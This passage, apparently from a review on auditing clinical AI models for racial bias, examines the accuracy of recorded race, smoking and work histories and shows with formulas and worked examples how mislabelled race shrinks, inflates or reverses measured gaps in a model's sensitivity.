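All these error rates depend on taking the answer given to the researchers as correct. Sohn and colleagues adopted this standard because federal policy treats race as a social construct and self-reported race as "accurate by definition". Freed and colleagues accept that a social construct can have no absolute gold standard, but argue that checking a record requires some standard. A critic could reply that a mismatch shows only that two measures differ, because the clerk recorded how the patient looked, the patient reported an identity, and neither made a mistake.

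The objection is correct for audits that need observed race. But when an auditor reports a model's sensitivity among people who call themselves Black, a record that differs from the patient's own answer puts the patient in the wrong group.

In several of the studies, however, some of the answers treated as self-reports came from someone else. Parents answered for most of the children, and one person usually answers the census for a whole household. Some of the mismatches that Ouyang and colleagues found may therefore be disagreements between a patient and a relative.

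The surveys that asked people twice show roughly how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect record. If 4% of Black adults change their answer over several years, a hospital that correctly stored every earlier answer would still match only about 96% of them. The Michigan systems matched 71% to 91% of Black children, so changed answers probably explain only a small part of the shortfall. For people of mixed race, a perfect record would match only about 48%. The 35% found in Kansas City is not far below that, which suggests that much of the apparent error for multiracial patients may come from people changing their answers. The comparison is loose, because the surveys covered adults and Cowden and colleagues asked about children.

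## How accurate self-reported smoking and work histories are

None of the three models in the lung cancer audit uses a person's smoking or work history, so those histories matter only when the auditors try to explain a gap. If participants misremember what they smoked, or if the same answer reflects different exposures in different groups, the auditors may accept a wrong explanation or miss the right one.

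### Current smoking, checked against cotinine

The body converts nicotine into cotinine, which stays in the blood for a day or two. A blood test can therefore detect a smoker who claims to have quit. Second-hand smoke also produces some cotinine, so researchers set a cutoff above the level that such exposure can produce.

*Serum cotinine verification of self-reported smoking status among adults* (2020) compared self-reported smoking with blood cotinine levels in 2,335 people from a US national health survey whose age and smoking history qualified them for lung cancer screening. Of these, 52.6% said they smoked, but 60.8% had a smoker's level of cotinine. Almost everyone who said they smoked had a smoker's level, but so did about 17% of those who said they had quit.

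That is far worse than among adults in general. In *Factors associated with discrepancies between self-reports*, only 1.4% of people who called themselves non-smokers had a smoker's level of cotinine. But most non-smokers in the general population have no smoking to conceal, while everyone eligible for screening has smoked heavily and recently.

Nicotine patches and gum also raise cotinine, so some of the people who seemed to be hiding that they smoked might have quit. *Comparing cotinine and NNAL verification of self-reported smoking status* (2021) also tested for NNAL, a by-product of a carcinogen found in tobacco but not in patches or gum. Among 652 people eligible for screening, about 90% of smokers reported smoking, whichever test identified them. Patches and gum therefore explain little of the discrepancy between self-reports and cotinine tests. The two studies drew on overlapping years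 of the same survey, so they are not independent.

People in screening trials seem to report their smoking more accurately. *Biochemical verification of the self-reported smoking status* (2016) reports that among men in the Dutch-Belgian NELSON screening trial, 98% of smokers and 98% of non-smokers described themselves correctly. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.96, compared with 0.83 in the US survey. *Validity of Self-Reported Smoking Status Among Lung Cancer Screening Participants* gives similar figures for another trial, between 91% and 100%. However, only 199 of the 475 men selected in the NELSON trial supplied both a questionnaire and a blood sample, and men who were hiding their smoking had a good reason not to supply both.

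The National Lung Screening Trial accepted current smokers and people who had quit within 15 years, so few participants needed to lie about current smoking to get in. About 52 in every 100 said they had quit. Of those 52, nine were still smoking if their answers were as inaccurate as those in the national survey, or one or two if they were as accurate as those of the NELSON men.

The evidence on race is mixed. *Sociodemographic characteristics and diabetes predict invalid self-reported non-smoking* (Fisher, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) examined 1,483 Americans aged 45 or over whose cotinine levels showed that they smoked. Among them, 8.5% of Black smokers, 5.8% of White smokers and 5.1% of Mexican American smokers denied smoking. In the later surveys, self-reports were least accurate among White people, although the difference was small.

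The choice of cutoff may explain part of this conflict. Fisher and colleagues used one cutoff for everyone, while the 2020 study used a different cutoff for each racial group. Black smokers have higher cotinine than White smokers who report the same number of cigarettes, so a single cutoff probably detected more light smokers in the Black group, and light smokers may be the most likely to call themselves non-smokers.

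Fisher and colleagues found larger differences by education and age. Smokers who had not finished high school were about twice as likely to deny smoking as those who had (8.6% versus 4.4%), and smokers aged 65 or over were more than three times as likely to do so as younger smokers (12.6% versus 3.6%). The lung cancer audit also found gaps by education and age, and errors in smoking status may matter more for those gaps than for the gap by race.

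### A lifetime of smoking, from memory

No blood test can measure how much a person smoked decades ago, so researchers who want to check self-reported pack-years mostly ask people the same questions twice. This measures the reliability of the answers but not their validity.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Web-Based Retrospective Self-Report of Tobacco Exposure and Risk*, 1,229 people answered an online questionnaire twice, and their starting ages and lifetime pack-years were highly consistent. Small inconsistencies can still move people across a pack-year threshold. In *Reliability of self-reported smoking history and its implications for lung cancer screening* (2020), 8 of 102 people reported at least 30 pack-years on one occasion but not on the other. For a threshold of 20 pack-years, the number was 12. Current smokers were less consistent than former smokers.

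People remember when they smoked better than how much they smoked. In *Time and age trends in smoking cessation in Europe*, participants gave consistent starting ages when asked again up to two decades later. The age at which former smokers said they had quit rose by an average of two years over 20 years, but the researchers thought this was probably because people had relapsed and quit again, in which case both answers could have been right at the time.

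People have trouble counting their cigarettes even over a single day. In *Environmental Context and Reporting Completeness of Event-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment*, young adults reported each cigarette as they smoked it and also filled in a daily diary. The two counts agreed on only 56.3% of days. On most of the other days the diary count was higher, perhaps because people forgot to report some cigarettes at the time. The participants were light smokers who averaged about five cigarettes a day, and heavy smokers with fixed habits may count more accurately.

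Many heavy smokers don't count cigarettes. In the interviews for *Understanding Patient Perspectives on Digital Smoking History Data Collection*, regular smokers preferred to answer in packs, while people with variable habits preferred to give a number of cigarettes. A man who smokes 17 cigarettes a day and a man who smokes 23 may both say "a pack". After 40 years their true totals are 34 and 46 pack-years, but both are recorded as 40.

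Rounding can distort a light smoker's pack-years more than a heavy smoker's. If people round to the nearest ten cigarettes, the record understates pack-years by 17% for a woman who smokes 12 a day and by 9% for a woman who smokes 22 a day. Black smokers in the United States smoke fewer cigarettes a day on average than White smokers, so rounding could produce larger proportional errors in their records.

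### Whether equal pack-years mean equal exposure

Even an accurate pack-year total can hide differences in lung cancer risk. Twenty years at two packs a day and forty years at one pack a day both come to 40 pack-years, but the longer history probably carries the greater risk. *Pack-Year Smoking History* (Potter, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which years smoked predicted lung cancer better than cigarettes per day. *Occupational risk factors have to be considered* compared 246 people with lung cancer and 531 without it, and found that the patients had more pack-years mostly because they had smoked for longer.

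This matters for comparisons by race because Black and White Americans tend to accumulate pack-years differently. According to *Do Lung Cancer Eligibility Criteria Align with Risk among Blacks and Hispanics?*, the average among people aged 55 to 77 who had ever smoked was 29.5 pack-years for White people, 21.4 for Black people and 16.9 for Hispanic people. Potter and colleagues studied lung cancer patients in the Southern Community Cohort Study, an American study in which about two thirds of the current and former smokers were Black. They found that the typical Black patient had smoked for almost as long as the typical White patient, but far fewer cigarettes a day.

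Potter and colleagues also tested a proposed change to the screening rules. The national guideline, issued by the US Preventive Services Task Force, recommends screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and who smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The proposed rule would require 20 years of smoking instead of 20 pack-years. The table gives the results for both rules.

| | Black | White |
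|---|---|---|
| Median cigarettes per day, lung cancer patients | 12 | 20 |
| Median years smoked, lung cancer patients | 43 | 45 |
| Median pack-years, lung cancer patients | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| People with lung cancer who qualify at 20 pack-years | 57.6% | 74.0% |
| People with lung cancer who qualify at 20 years | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| People without lung cancer who qualify at 20 pack-years | 36.4% | 50.3% |
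| People without lung cancer who qualify at 20 years | 70.7% | 61.5% |

The new rule would close the racial gap among people with cancer, but it would also screen about twice as many Black participants without it. Potter and colleagues reply that many of these people have smoked for decades and may still develop cancer. Blume and Aldrich used the same cohort in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility* and considered the extra screening excessive. They preferred separate thresholds for each race, which selected 71% to 74% of the people with cancer in both groups and only about half of those without it. Requiring 30 years of smoking may be a compromise. HealthDay's *30-Year Smoking Duration-Based Criteria Could Increase Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that, in a study of 105,261 people, this requirement could narrow the gaps in eligibility and catch more cancers.

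The case for using years of smoking is stronger when an auditor only wants to know whether two groups have similar smoking histories, because unnecessary scans aren't a concern. People also remember how many years they smoked better than how many cigarettes. But the number of cigarettes also affects risk, so the best comparison would use both figures, which the National Lung Screening Trial's file stores separately.

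The trial's entry rule, which required at least 30 pack-years and a minimum age of 55, makes this comparison more important. Someone who smokes 12 cigarettes a day needs 50 years to reach 30 pack-years, while someone who smokes 20 a day needs 30. If both started at 17, the lighter smoker could not join until 67, but the heavier smoker would have enough pack-years by 47. The trial's Black participants must therefore have smoked more heavily than most Black smokers, or for longer. Some of them could have the same pack-years as White participants but have smoked for many more years.

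People can also take in different amounts of smoke from the same cigarette. The National Cancer Institute notes that African Americans tend to smoke each cigarette for longer, which may expose them to more of its toxins. It adds that studies have suggested their bodies process those toxins differently.

The higher cotinine levels of Black smokers fit this account, but they could come from inhaling more smoke or from clearing cotinine more slowly. Only inhaling more smoke necessarily means more exposure to carcinogens, so an auditor can't correct pack-years simply by scaling them by the difference in cotinine. Pack-years probably understate exposure among Black smokers, but it is uncertain by how much.

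### Sixteen models that underestimate risk in Black smokers

If the same smoking history goes with a higher risk in one group, a model that relies on that history should predict too few cancers in that group. *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, June 2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked. Unlike Sybil and Venkadesh21, these models use facts such as age and smoking history to choose who should have a scan. For 11 of the 16, the number of cancers predicted among Black participants was less than 75% of the number that occurred.

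Wong reports in *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* that all 16 models underestimated lung cancer risk in Black participants, but 15 also underestimated it in White participants. Part of the underestimation is therefore not specific to Black smokers. When the researchers reweighted the participants, predictions for Black participants generally moved closer to the observed risk or exceeded it, so the underestimation also seems to depend on who joined the studies.

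Hidden smoking can explain only a little of the rest. Suppose a model gives a former smoker half the risk of a current smoker. If 8.5% of Black smokers said they had quit, as in the survey by Fisher and colleagues, the model would predict about 4% too few cancers among Black smokers, whereas most of the models predicted more than 25% too few.

Greater smoke intake could explain more of the shortfall. When a model predicts 75 cancers for every 100 that occur, the true risk is a third higher than predicted. If risk rose in direct proportion to smoke inhaled, Black smokers would have to inhale a third more smoke from each cigarette to explain the whole shortfall. The difference in intake could be smaller if part of the shortfall has the same cause as the shortfall among White participants.

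The cancer agency IARC, whose scientists led the study, points out in *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026) that developers built the models mainly on data from White people. The error could therefore persist through development, because a model fitted to White smokers reflects how much cancer goes with a given smoking history in that group. But this does not explain why the same recorded history goes with more cancer among Black smokers.

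Exposures that the models leave out, such as dust at work or polluted air at home, may explain this. Of the Black participants, 46% had no education beyond high school, compared with 15% to 34% in the other groups, and people with less schooling more often do dirty jobs. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* reports that removing race from one model made its predictions less accurate and left far fewer African Americans qualified for screening. The paper suggests that race can stand in for environmental and social risks that are hard for a clinic to record.

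Feng and colleagues also favour keeping race as a predictor, according to HealthDay (2026). Their reasoning may be sound for prediction, but it doesn't identify the cause, because adding race would improve the forecasts whether the missing factor was deeper inhalation, workplace dust or something else that differs between the groups.

Fifteen of the 16 models were also worse at telling future cancer patients from other people among Black participants than among White ones. If the models underestimated every Black smoker's risk by the same proportion, their ranking by predicted risk would not change. Something that varies among Black smokers must therefore be involved, such as errors in their smoking histories or exposures that only some of them had. A narrower range of true risks within the group would have a similar effect.

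*Association of Race With Lung Cancer Risk* describes an extreme case at a single screening centre, where more than 40% of patients were African American. Most of the African American patients whose screening found cancer had risk scores in the lower half of the range, while among White patients higher scores were associated with cancer. This result would be expected if the score left out something important, but one centre with a short follow-up can't establish that it did.

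### Jobs, substances and expert judgement

The missing exposure could plausibly come from work, but a work history is harder to check than a smoking history because most workplace dusts leave no blood marker comparable to cotinine decades later. Researchers instead compare what workers say with one of two substitutes for such a marker.

The first is expert assessment. A specialist in workplace hazards reads a description of each job, including the tasks, materials and ventilation, and judges what the worker probably breathed. The second is a job-exposure matrix, a table that assigns exposures to occupations. A simplified, invented one might look like this:

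| Occupation | Asbestos | Silica | Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation fitter, 1965 | High | Low | None |
| Sandblaster, 1965 | Low | High | Low |
| Stainless steel welder, 1965 | Low | None | High |

With a job-exposure matrix, workers only have to remember their jobs. Jobs are easier to remember than substances because workers use their job titles for years and see them on contracts and payslips. They may not know that a branded product contains asbestos, or notice a dust that has no smell. Employers' records can often confirm a job, but they rarely show what an individual employee inhaled.

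Neither expert assessment nor a job-exposure matrix measures a worker's true exposure. A matrix assigns every welder the same exposure, whether he worked outdoors or inside a tank. Experts have to guess about workplaces they never saw, so when an expert and a worker disagree, the worker may be right.

Percent agreement can also be misleading when an exposure is rare. Suppose a worker survey and an expert each identify 50 people out of 1,000 as exposed to asbestos, but only 25 are the same people. The two methods agree on 950 people, or 95%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance because both classify nearly everyone as unexposed, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.47. The survey missed half of the people the expert considered exposed, which an auditor could not tell from the 95% alone.

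Errors in a job-exposure matrix can differ by race when employers give Black and White workers different tasks. *Role of Occupation in Shaping Cancer Disparities* describes a study of American steelworkers in which lung cancer was concentrated among those who worked at the coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for the furnaces and give off carcinogenic fumes. Those with five or more years at the ovens had ten times the lung cancer risk of unexposed steelworkers, and 70% of them were Black. The National Lung Screening Trial would record a coke oven worker and a crane driver at the same mill identically. A matrix that assigned both the average exposure for steelworkers would understate the exposure of many Black workers and overstate that of many White workers.

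Answers can also depend on whether the questions are asked before or after a diagnosis. A man who has just learned that he has lung cancer may search his memory for a cause and recall a few months of asbestos work that a healthy man would forget. Suppose 20 of 100 patients and 20 of 100 healthy people worked with asbestos, but 18 of those patients remember and report it and only 12 of the healthy people do. The odds of reporting asbestos work are then 1.6 times as high among the patients, although both groups had the same exposure.

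The National Lung Screening Trial asked people about their work when they joined, before anyone knew who would develop cancer. This removes most of the risk that a cancer diagnosis affected their answers. Some participants may already have had a cough or an earlier lung disease that made them think about dust at work, but they could not have known the trial's results.

The trial's work histories also contain real information. Lung cancer risk rose with the number of years participants said they had spent welding or in foundries, after allowing for smoking. Those who had done both kinds of work had about a 48% higher risk. Random answers would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but a link across the whole trial does not show that the answers are equally accurate in every racial group.

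### Occupational exposure by race in the trial

Juon, Hong and colleagues, in *Racial disparities in occupational risks and lung cancer incidence* (2021), used these histories to compare Black and White participants. About 28% of all participants reported at least one occupational exposure, with 4.7% reporting asbestos and 6.5% reporting silica. Black participants reported exposure more often than White participants, overall and for each of those two substances.

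The asbestos figure probably comes directly from the questionnaire's question about asbestos work. Donatelli (2016), in *Outcomes among patients with self-reported occupational exposures in the NLST*, also found that about 5% reported such work. But the National Cancer Institute's list of variables has no question about silica exposure, so any silica figure has to be inferred from other answers, most plausibly those about sandblasting, hard rock mining and foundry work.

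That inference can count unexposed people as exposed and miss people who were exposed. A foundry's bookkeeper counts as exposed to silica, but a stonemason, a potter and a tunneller do not, because the form does not list their trades. The direct question about asbestos can also miss exposure, because a car mechanic who ground down brake linings, or a plumber who cut through old pipe insulation, may never have thought of it as asbestos work. If Black participants more often did such jobs without knowing that the dust contained asbestos, the trial would understate the difference in exposure between the races.

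The share of people who count as exposed can vary widely between studies. In *Occupational risk factors have to be considered*, more than half of the participants, with and without lung cancer, had been exposed to silica, and the same was true of asbestos. Those participants may have lived in an area with more heavy industry, so the trial did not necessarily miss most of its exposed workers. But the difference is a reason not to treat 6.5% as firm.

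Juon and colleagues found that current smokers with any occupational exposure had about twice the odds of lung cancer of former smokers with none (an odds ratio of 2.01). The odds ratio was 2.35 for silica and 1.97 for asbestos. The groups compared differ in both smoking and work exposure, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of either. If, for example, current smokers without any exposure had 1.8 times the odds of the same former smokers, work exposure would add only about 12% to the odds among current smokers.

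During the trial, 4.3% of African American and 3.9% of White participants were diagnosed with lung cancer, so the odds were about 11% higher for African Americans. After Juon and colleagues adjusted for other factors, including smoking status and occupational exposure, the odds were 24% to 25% higher. The recorded differences in smoking and work therefore did not explain African Americans' higher rate of cancer. The confidence interval begins at 1% higher odds, so the true difference could be very small. If the difference is real, it fits the 2026 comparison of risk models, in which Black smokers also developed more cancer than their recorded histories predicted.

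## What mislabelled patients do to a measured gap

When a hospital records some patients in the wrong racial group, each recorded group includes people who belong in the other, so the two usually look more alike than they are. A short formula gives the size of this effect in the simplest case.

### Two groups

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so the calculation can leave out everyone else. Suppose every cancer patient belongs to group A or group B, and the model's true sensitivity is sA in group A and sB in group B. Let vA be the predictive value of the label "A" among cancer patients, which is the share of those recorded in A who place themselves in A. The remaining 1 − vA belong to B. Let vB be the corresponding value for the label "B".

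The calculation needs one assumption: within each true group, the model catches the same share of cancers among mislabelled patients as among correctly labelled ones. Each measured sensitivity is then a weighted average of the two true ones:

measured sensitivity for A = vA × sA + (1 − vA) × sB

measured sensitivity for B = vB × sB + (1 − vB) × sA

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting terms gives

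measured gap = (vA + vB − 1) × true gap

With perfect labels the multiplier is 1. If vA and vB add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the true groups and the measured gap is zero. In between, errors shrink a gap but cannot create one. Errors can reverse a gap only if the labels are worse than random.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved an equivalent rule for training models. If the labels have a multiplier of 0.8, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 0.10 should keep the measured gap below 0.08. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derived the same shrinkage for race assigned from people's names within a single area.

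The clinics that Klinger and colleagues studied identified 70.9% of Black patients as Black and wrongly labelled 1.2% of the others. Suppose a hospital's records have those error rates, and a model's true sensitivity is 0.39 for Black patients and 0.69 for everyone else, a gap of 0.30. The measured gap depends on how many of the cancer patients are Black:

| Black share of cancer patients | vA (label "Black") | vB (label "other") | Measured gap |
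|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

If 5% of a hospital's 1,000 cancer patients are Black, it correctly labels about 35 of those 50 patients. It also labels about 11 of the other 950 as Black, so roughly a quarter of the recorded Black group is not Black. If 30% are Black, it correctly labels about 213 of 300 and wrongly adds only 8 others. The American Indian label also had a low predictive value among veterans because American Indian patients were a small share of the total.

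The distortion grows again when the group is very large. When half the patients are Black, nearly all those recorded as Black are Black, but so are about 145 of the 640 recorded as "other", which lowers the sensitivity measured for that group.

The same formula works for specificity, with predictive values calculated among people without cancer. It does not work for the AUROC, because a mislabelled patient changes which pairs the auditor compares. Suppose a model scores all Black patients 0.4 if they have cancer and 0.2 if they don't, and all White patients 0.7 and 0.5. It ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both AUROCs are 1. If a tenth of the patients recorded as Black are really White, about 9% of the pairs in that group compare a Black patient who has cancer (0.4) with a White patient who doesn't (0.5). The model ranks those pairs wrongly, so the measured AUROC falls to 0.91.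 If only 1% of the patients recorded as White are Black, the AUROC for that group stays at about 0.99. The audit finds a gap of 0.08 that does not exist, even though the labelling errors had nothing to do with the model.

Wrong group labels can also hamper training meant to give groups equal AUROCs. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tested this by flipping a random share of the group labels in three datasets. Existing training methods left larger AUROC gaps as more labels were flipped. The paper's own method, designed for noisy labels, left smaller gaps than those methods did.

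### Errors that depend on the model's output

Labelling errors are often differential, meaning that the error rate depends on the model's output. Suppose a clerk guesses each patient's race at registration. Patients the model flags come back for further tests, where a nurse asks them their race and corrects many of the clerk's mistakes. Nobody corrects the records of patients the model missed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 cancer patients at this hospital, 200 are Black and 800 are White. The records list the correct race for 95% of the Black patients the model flagged, 60% of the Black patients it missed, and all the White patients.

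| True sensitivity | Cancers caught, recorded as Black | Cancers caught, recorded as White |
|---|---|---|
| Black 60%, White 60% | 114 of 162 (70%) | 486 of 838 (58%) |
| Black 50%, White 60% | 95 of 155 (61%) | 485 of 845 (57%) |

In the first row, the model performs equally well for both groups but appears 12 points better for Black patients in the audit. In the second, it is 10 points worse for Black patients but appears 4 points better. Fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong in either case, so an auditor who checked only the overall accuracy of the records would see no cause for concern.

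Labelling errors can also depend on the model's output indirectly, through where people live. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about loans. In a rich neighbourhood, 70% of residents belong to an advantaged group, and in a poor one, 70% belong to a disadvantaged group. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval is 40 points. An auditor who assigns each applicant to the neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points. Assigning patients to groups this way could similarly exaggerate a gap in a cancer model's sensitivity if the rich neighbourhood's hospital had a better scanner.

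In Reid and colleagues' Florida data, only a quarter of the mothers recorded as American Indian in hospital records were labelled correctly. Under the two-group formula, this should have shrunk any difference between American Indian mothers and others to about a quarter of its true size. Instead, American Indian mothers' complication rate was 79% higher in the hospital records than in the birth certificates. Mixing alone could explain this only if the wrongly recorded women had about twice the complication rate of American Indian mothers. Otherwise, hospitals must have been more likely to record an American Indian mother correctly if she had complications.

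### Three or more groups

With three groups, even labelling errors unrelated to the model can create or reverse a gap. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.70 for both Black and White patients and 0.40 for Hispanic patients. The label "Black" is always right, but a tenth of the patients recorded as White are Hispanic. The measured sensitivity for White patients is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67, so the model appears to work better for Black patients than for White patients. If the true sensitivity for White patients were 0.72, the measured figure would be about 0.69, turning a 2-point gap in their favour into a 1-point gap against them.

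The two-group formula fails here because the difference between the Black and White figures also depends on a third group. The figure measured for each label is an average of the true figures for all the groups, weighted by each group's share of the people with that label. An auditor therefore needs a full table of which groups the records confuse, and how often.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) derived this rule and tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They used each voter's age, gender and postal area to estimate what the voter would pay for car insurance, assuming a standard car and a clean driving record. They then replaced self-reported race with race inferred from names and addresses. This method labelled only about 65% of Black voters as Black, and 26% of the voters it labelled as Black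 were not Black.

Grouped by self-reported race, Black voters paid $2.66 a month more in premiums than White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported race and then regrouped the voters by inferred race. The gap fell to $1.71, as expected when groups are mixed. But when they used each voter's own premium, the gap by inferred race was $3.42, larger than the gap by self-reported race.

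The gap is larger with inferred race because the inference relies on addresses. It tends to classify people in mostly Black areas as Black, and insurers charge more in those areas whatever the driver's race. Even after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). This is an extreme case because their premiums vary only by area, age and gender. A cancer model that uses scans has a weaker link to addresses, although people from the same area often use the same hospital and scanner.

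### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors infer race when they have no record of it, or when too many values are missing. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and updates it using the person's address:

probability of a race, given surname and area ∝ share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race's whole population who live in the area

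Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. A woman with that surname lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that she is Black is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 0.6), or about 73%.

This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That is only roughly true, because relatives often live near each other, and a broad category such as "Asian" combines groups with different surnames who live in different places.

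The auditor then has to turn these probabilities into a gap, and the choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose a town has 200 cancer patients, 100 with each of two surnames. Of those with the first surname, 80% are Black and 20% are White, and for the second the shares are reversed. The model catches 45% of the cancers among patients with the first surname and 63% among those with the second. Three methods give three different gaps:

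| Method | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each patient the most likely race | 0.450 | 0.630 | 0.180 |
| Count each patient partly in both groups | 0.486 | 0.594 | 0.108 |
| Solve for the two sensitivities | 0.390 | 0.690 | 0.300 |

The first method, thresholding, treats a person's guessed race as their actual race. Some auditors use a stricter cutoff, such as 90% probability, and drop everyone below it. Chen and colleagues tried several cutoffs on about 17 million mortgage applications that included self-reported race, inferring race from addresses alone. Thresholding exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, and the size of the error changed with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

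Chen and colleagues proposed the second method, weighting, which counts a patient with the first surname as 0.8 of a Black patient and 0.2 of a White one. The result is correct if race makes no further difference to the model's detection rate once the auditor knows a patient's name and address. In this example, the model would have to catch 45% of cancers among both Black and White patients with the first surname. If the model misses a larger share of cancers among Black patients than among White neighbours with the same name, weighting understates the gap, as it did in the mortgage data.

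The third method makes the opposite assumption, that the surname makes no further difference once the auditor knows a patient's race and address. The model then has one sensitivity for Black patients and one for White patients, whatever their names, and the two surnames give two equations:

0.8 × Black + 0.2 × White = 0.45

0.2 × Black + 0.8 × White = 0.63

The only solution is 0.39 and 0.69. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, developed this idea into a method that handles thousands of surnames at once. They tested it on North Carolina voters. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1 points, and theirs estimated it at 48.5.

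Their assumption seems plausible for a model that reads scans and never receives the patient's name, but it can fail if the categories are too broad. For example, if a model works less well for patients of Chinese descent than for those of Indian descent, surnames will predict its errors among Asian patients. The method also needs names and addresses, which public trial data normally omit. It would need far more cancer scans from Black participants than the 28 in the lung cancer audit.

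BISG needs tables of surnames by race, which few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues replaced these tables with lists of names typical of each group, some of which they generated with large language models. Their list of Asian surnames included "Lee", but most Florida voters with that name are White or Black, so they combined the lists with data on where each group lives. With McCartan and colleagues' correction, the resulting estimates of racial gaps were nearly identical to those from standard BISG. The method also performed well on religious groups in Lebanon's voter registry, for which no such surname tables exist. It could let auditors study groups that official categories merge, but it still depends on the assumption that names and addresses are unrelated within each group.

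### Bounds on the gap

The data for the two surnames can't distinguish a gap of 0.108 from one of 0.300, because both fit the observed 45% and 63% exactly. More patients with the same two surnames would not settle which is correct. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that the gap usually can't be determined when one dataset holds the model's results, another holds race, and the two share only proxies such as names. They proposed reporting every gap that fits the data instead of choosing one.

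For the first surname, 80 of the 100 patients are Black and the model caught 45 cancers. At most 20 of those were in White patients, so between 25 and 45 were in Black patients. For the second surname, 20 of the 100 patients are Black and the model caught 63 cancers, of which between 0 and 20 were in Black patients. Altogether, the model caught between 25 and 65 cancers among the 100 Black patients. Since it caught 108 in total, it caught between 43 and 83 among the 100 White patients. The gap could therefore be anything from 58 points in favour of White patients (83 against 25) to 22 points in favour of Black patients (65 against 43).

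Better proxies narrow the range quickly. If 98% of people with the first surname were Black and 98% of those with the second were White, and the true sensitivities were still 0.39 and 0.69, the gap would be between 25 and 33 points by the same reasoning.

The method assumes only that both datasets describe the same population. The example also assumes that the auditor knows the racial mix of the cancer patients. An auditor who knows only the racial mix of all patients with each surname would get a wider range.

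Wide ranges are the method's main weakness. Kallus and colleagues applied it to mortgage approvals, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap but also zero, so the data could not show which group the lenders favoured.

They had more success with a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, which they tested on data from 4,891 patients. They measured sensitivity, here the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one. They used genetic variants as proxies because these are related to both race and the right dose. The range showed that sensitivity was lower for Asian patients than for White patients. But even after the researchers added patients' other medicines as a proxy, the range for Black and White patients included gaps in both directions. A range like that can't establish whether the model's sensitivity differs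 between the two groups, but it gives an auditor reason not to trust a single estimate from the same data.

### Checking a sample of patients

An auditor who can contact some patients can ask them their race and use the answers to correct the measured gap. In the simplest version, the auditor estimates vA and vB from a random sample of cancer patients and divides the measured gap by vA + vB − 1. For the hospital where 5% of cancer patients are Black, dividing 0.222 by 0.74 gives the true gap of 0.30.

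The correction depends on accurate estimates of vA and vB. If the auditor checked 47 patients recorded as Black and about 76% of the labels were right, the 95% confidence interval for vA would run from about 0.63 to 0.88. The corrected gap could then be from 0.26 to 0.36, before allowing for sampling error in the measured gap. When the labels are less accurate, the auditor divides by a smaller number, so an error in that number changes the corrected gap more.

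Predictive values from another hospital can be misleading even if its staff make errors at the same rates. The multiplier is 0.85 at a hospital where 30% of cancer patients are Black and 0.74 at one where 5% are. Using 0.85 at the second hospital would give a corrected gap of 0.26.

Dividing by a single multiplier also assumes that errors in recorded race are unrelated to the model's output. An auditor can avoid that assumption by checking flagged and missed patients separately. In the example where a gap reversed, the hospital recorded 485 flagged and 360 missed cancer patients as White. If the auditor asked a random fifth of the flagged patients and a random quarter of the missed ones their race, the auditor would expect to find about 1 Black patient among the 97 flagged and about 10 among the 90 missed. Scaled up, that is 5 flagged and 40 missed Black patients recorded as White. Adding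 them to the 95 flagged and 60 missed patients correctly recorded as Black gives 100 of each, and the true sensitivity of 50%. The auditor would also have to check the patients recorded as Black, and an estimate that depends on finding one person among 97 is rough.

Some patients will not answer. This matters little if they are a random subset, but if people whom the model missed are less willing to talk to the hospital, the sample has the same kind of bias as the records. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares labels missing at random with labels missing non-randomly, and argues that the way labels go missing can change both the gap an audit reports and the remedy it selects.

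A newer approach makes better use of the patients outside the sample. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, studied audits where many patients have model scores but doctors have confirmed only a few diagnoses. In each group, they used the confirmed diagnoses to estimate a patient's probability of having the disease, given the model's score and other clinical information. They then filled in the missing diagnoses with these probabilities and calculated the gap from the larger dataset. In two medical audits, one using health records and one using images, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of confirmed diagnoses would.

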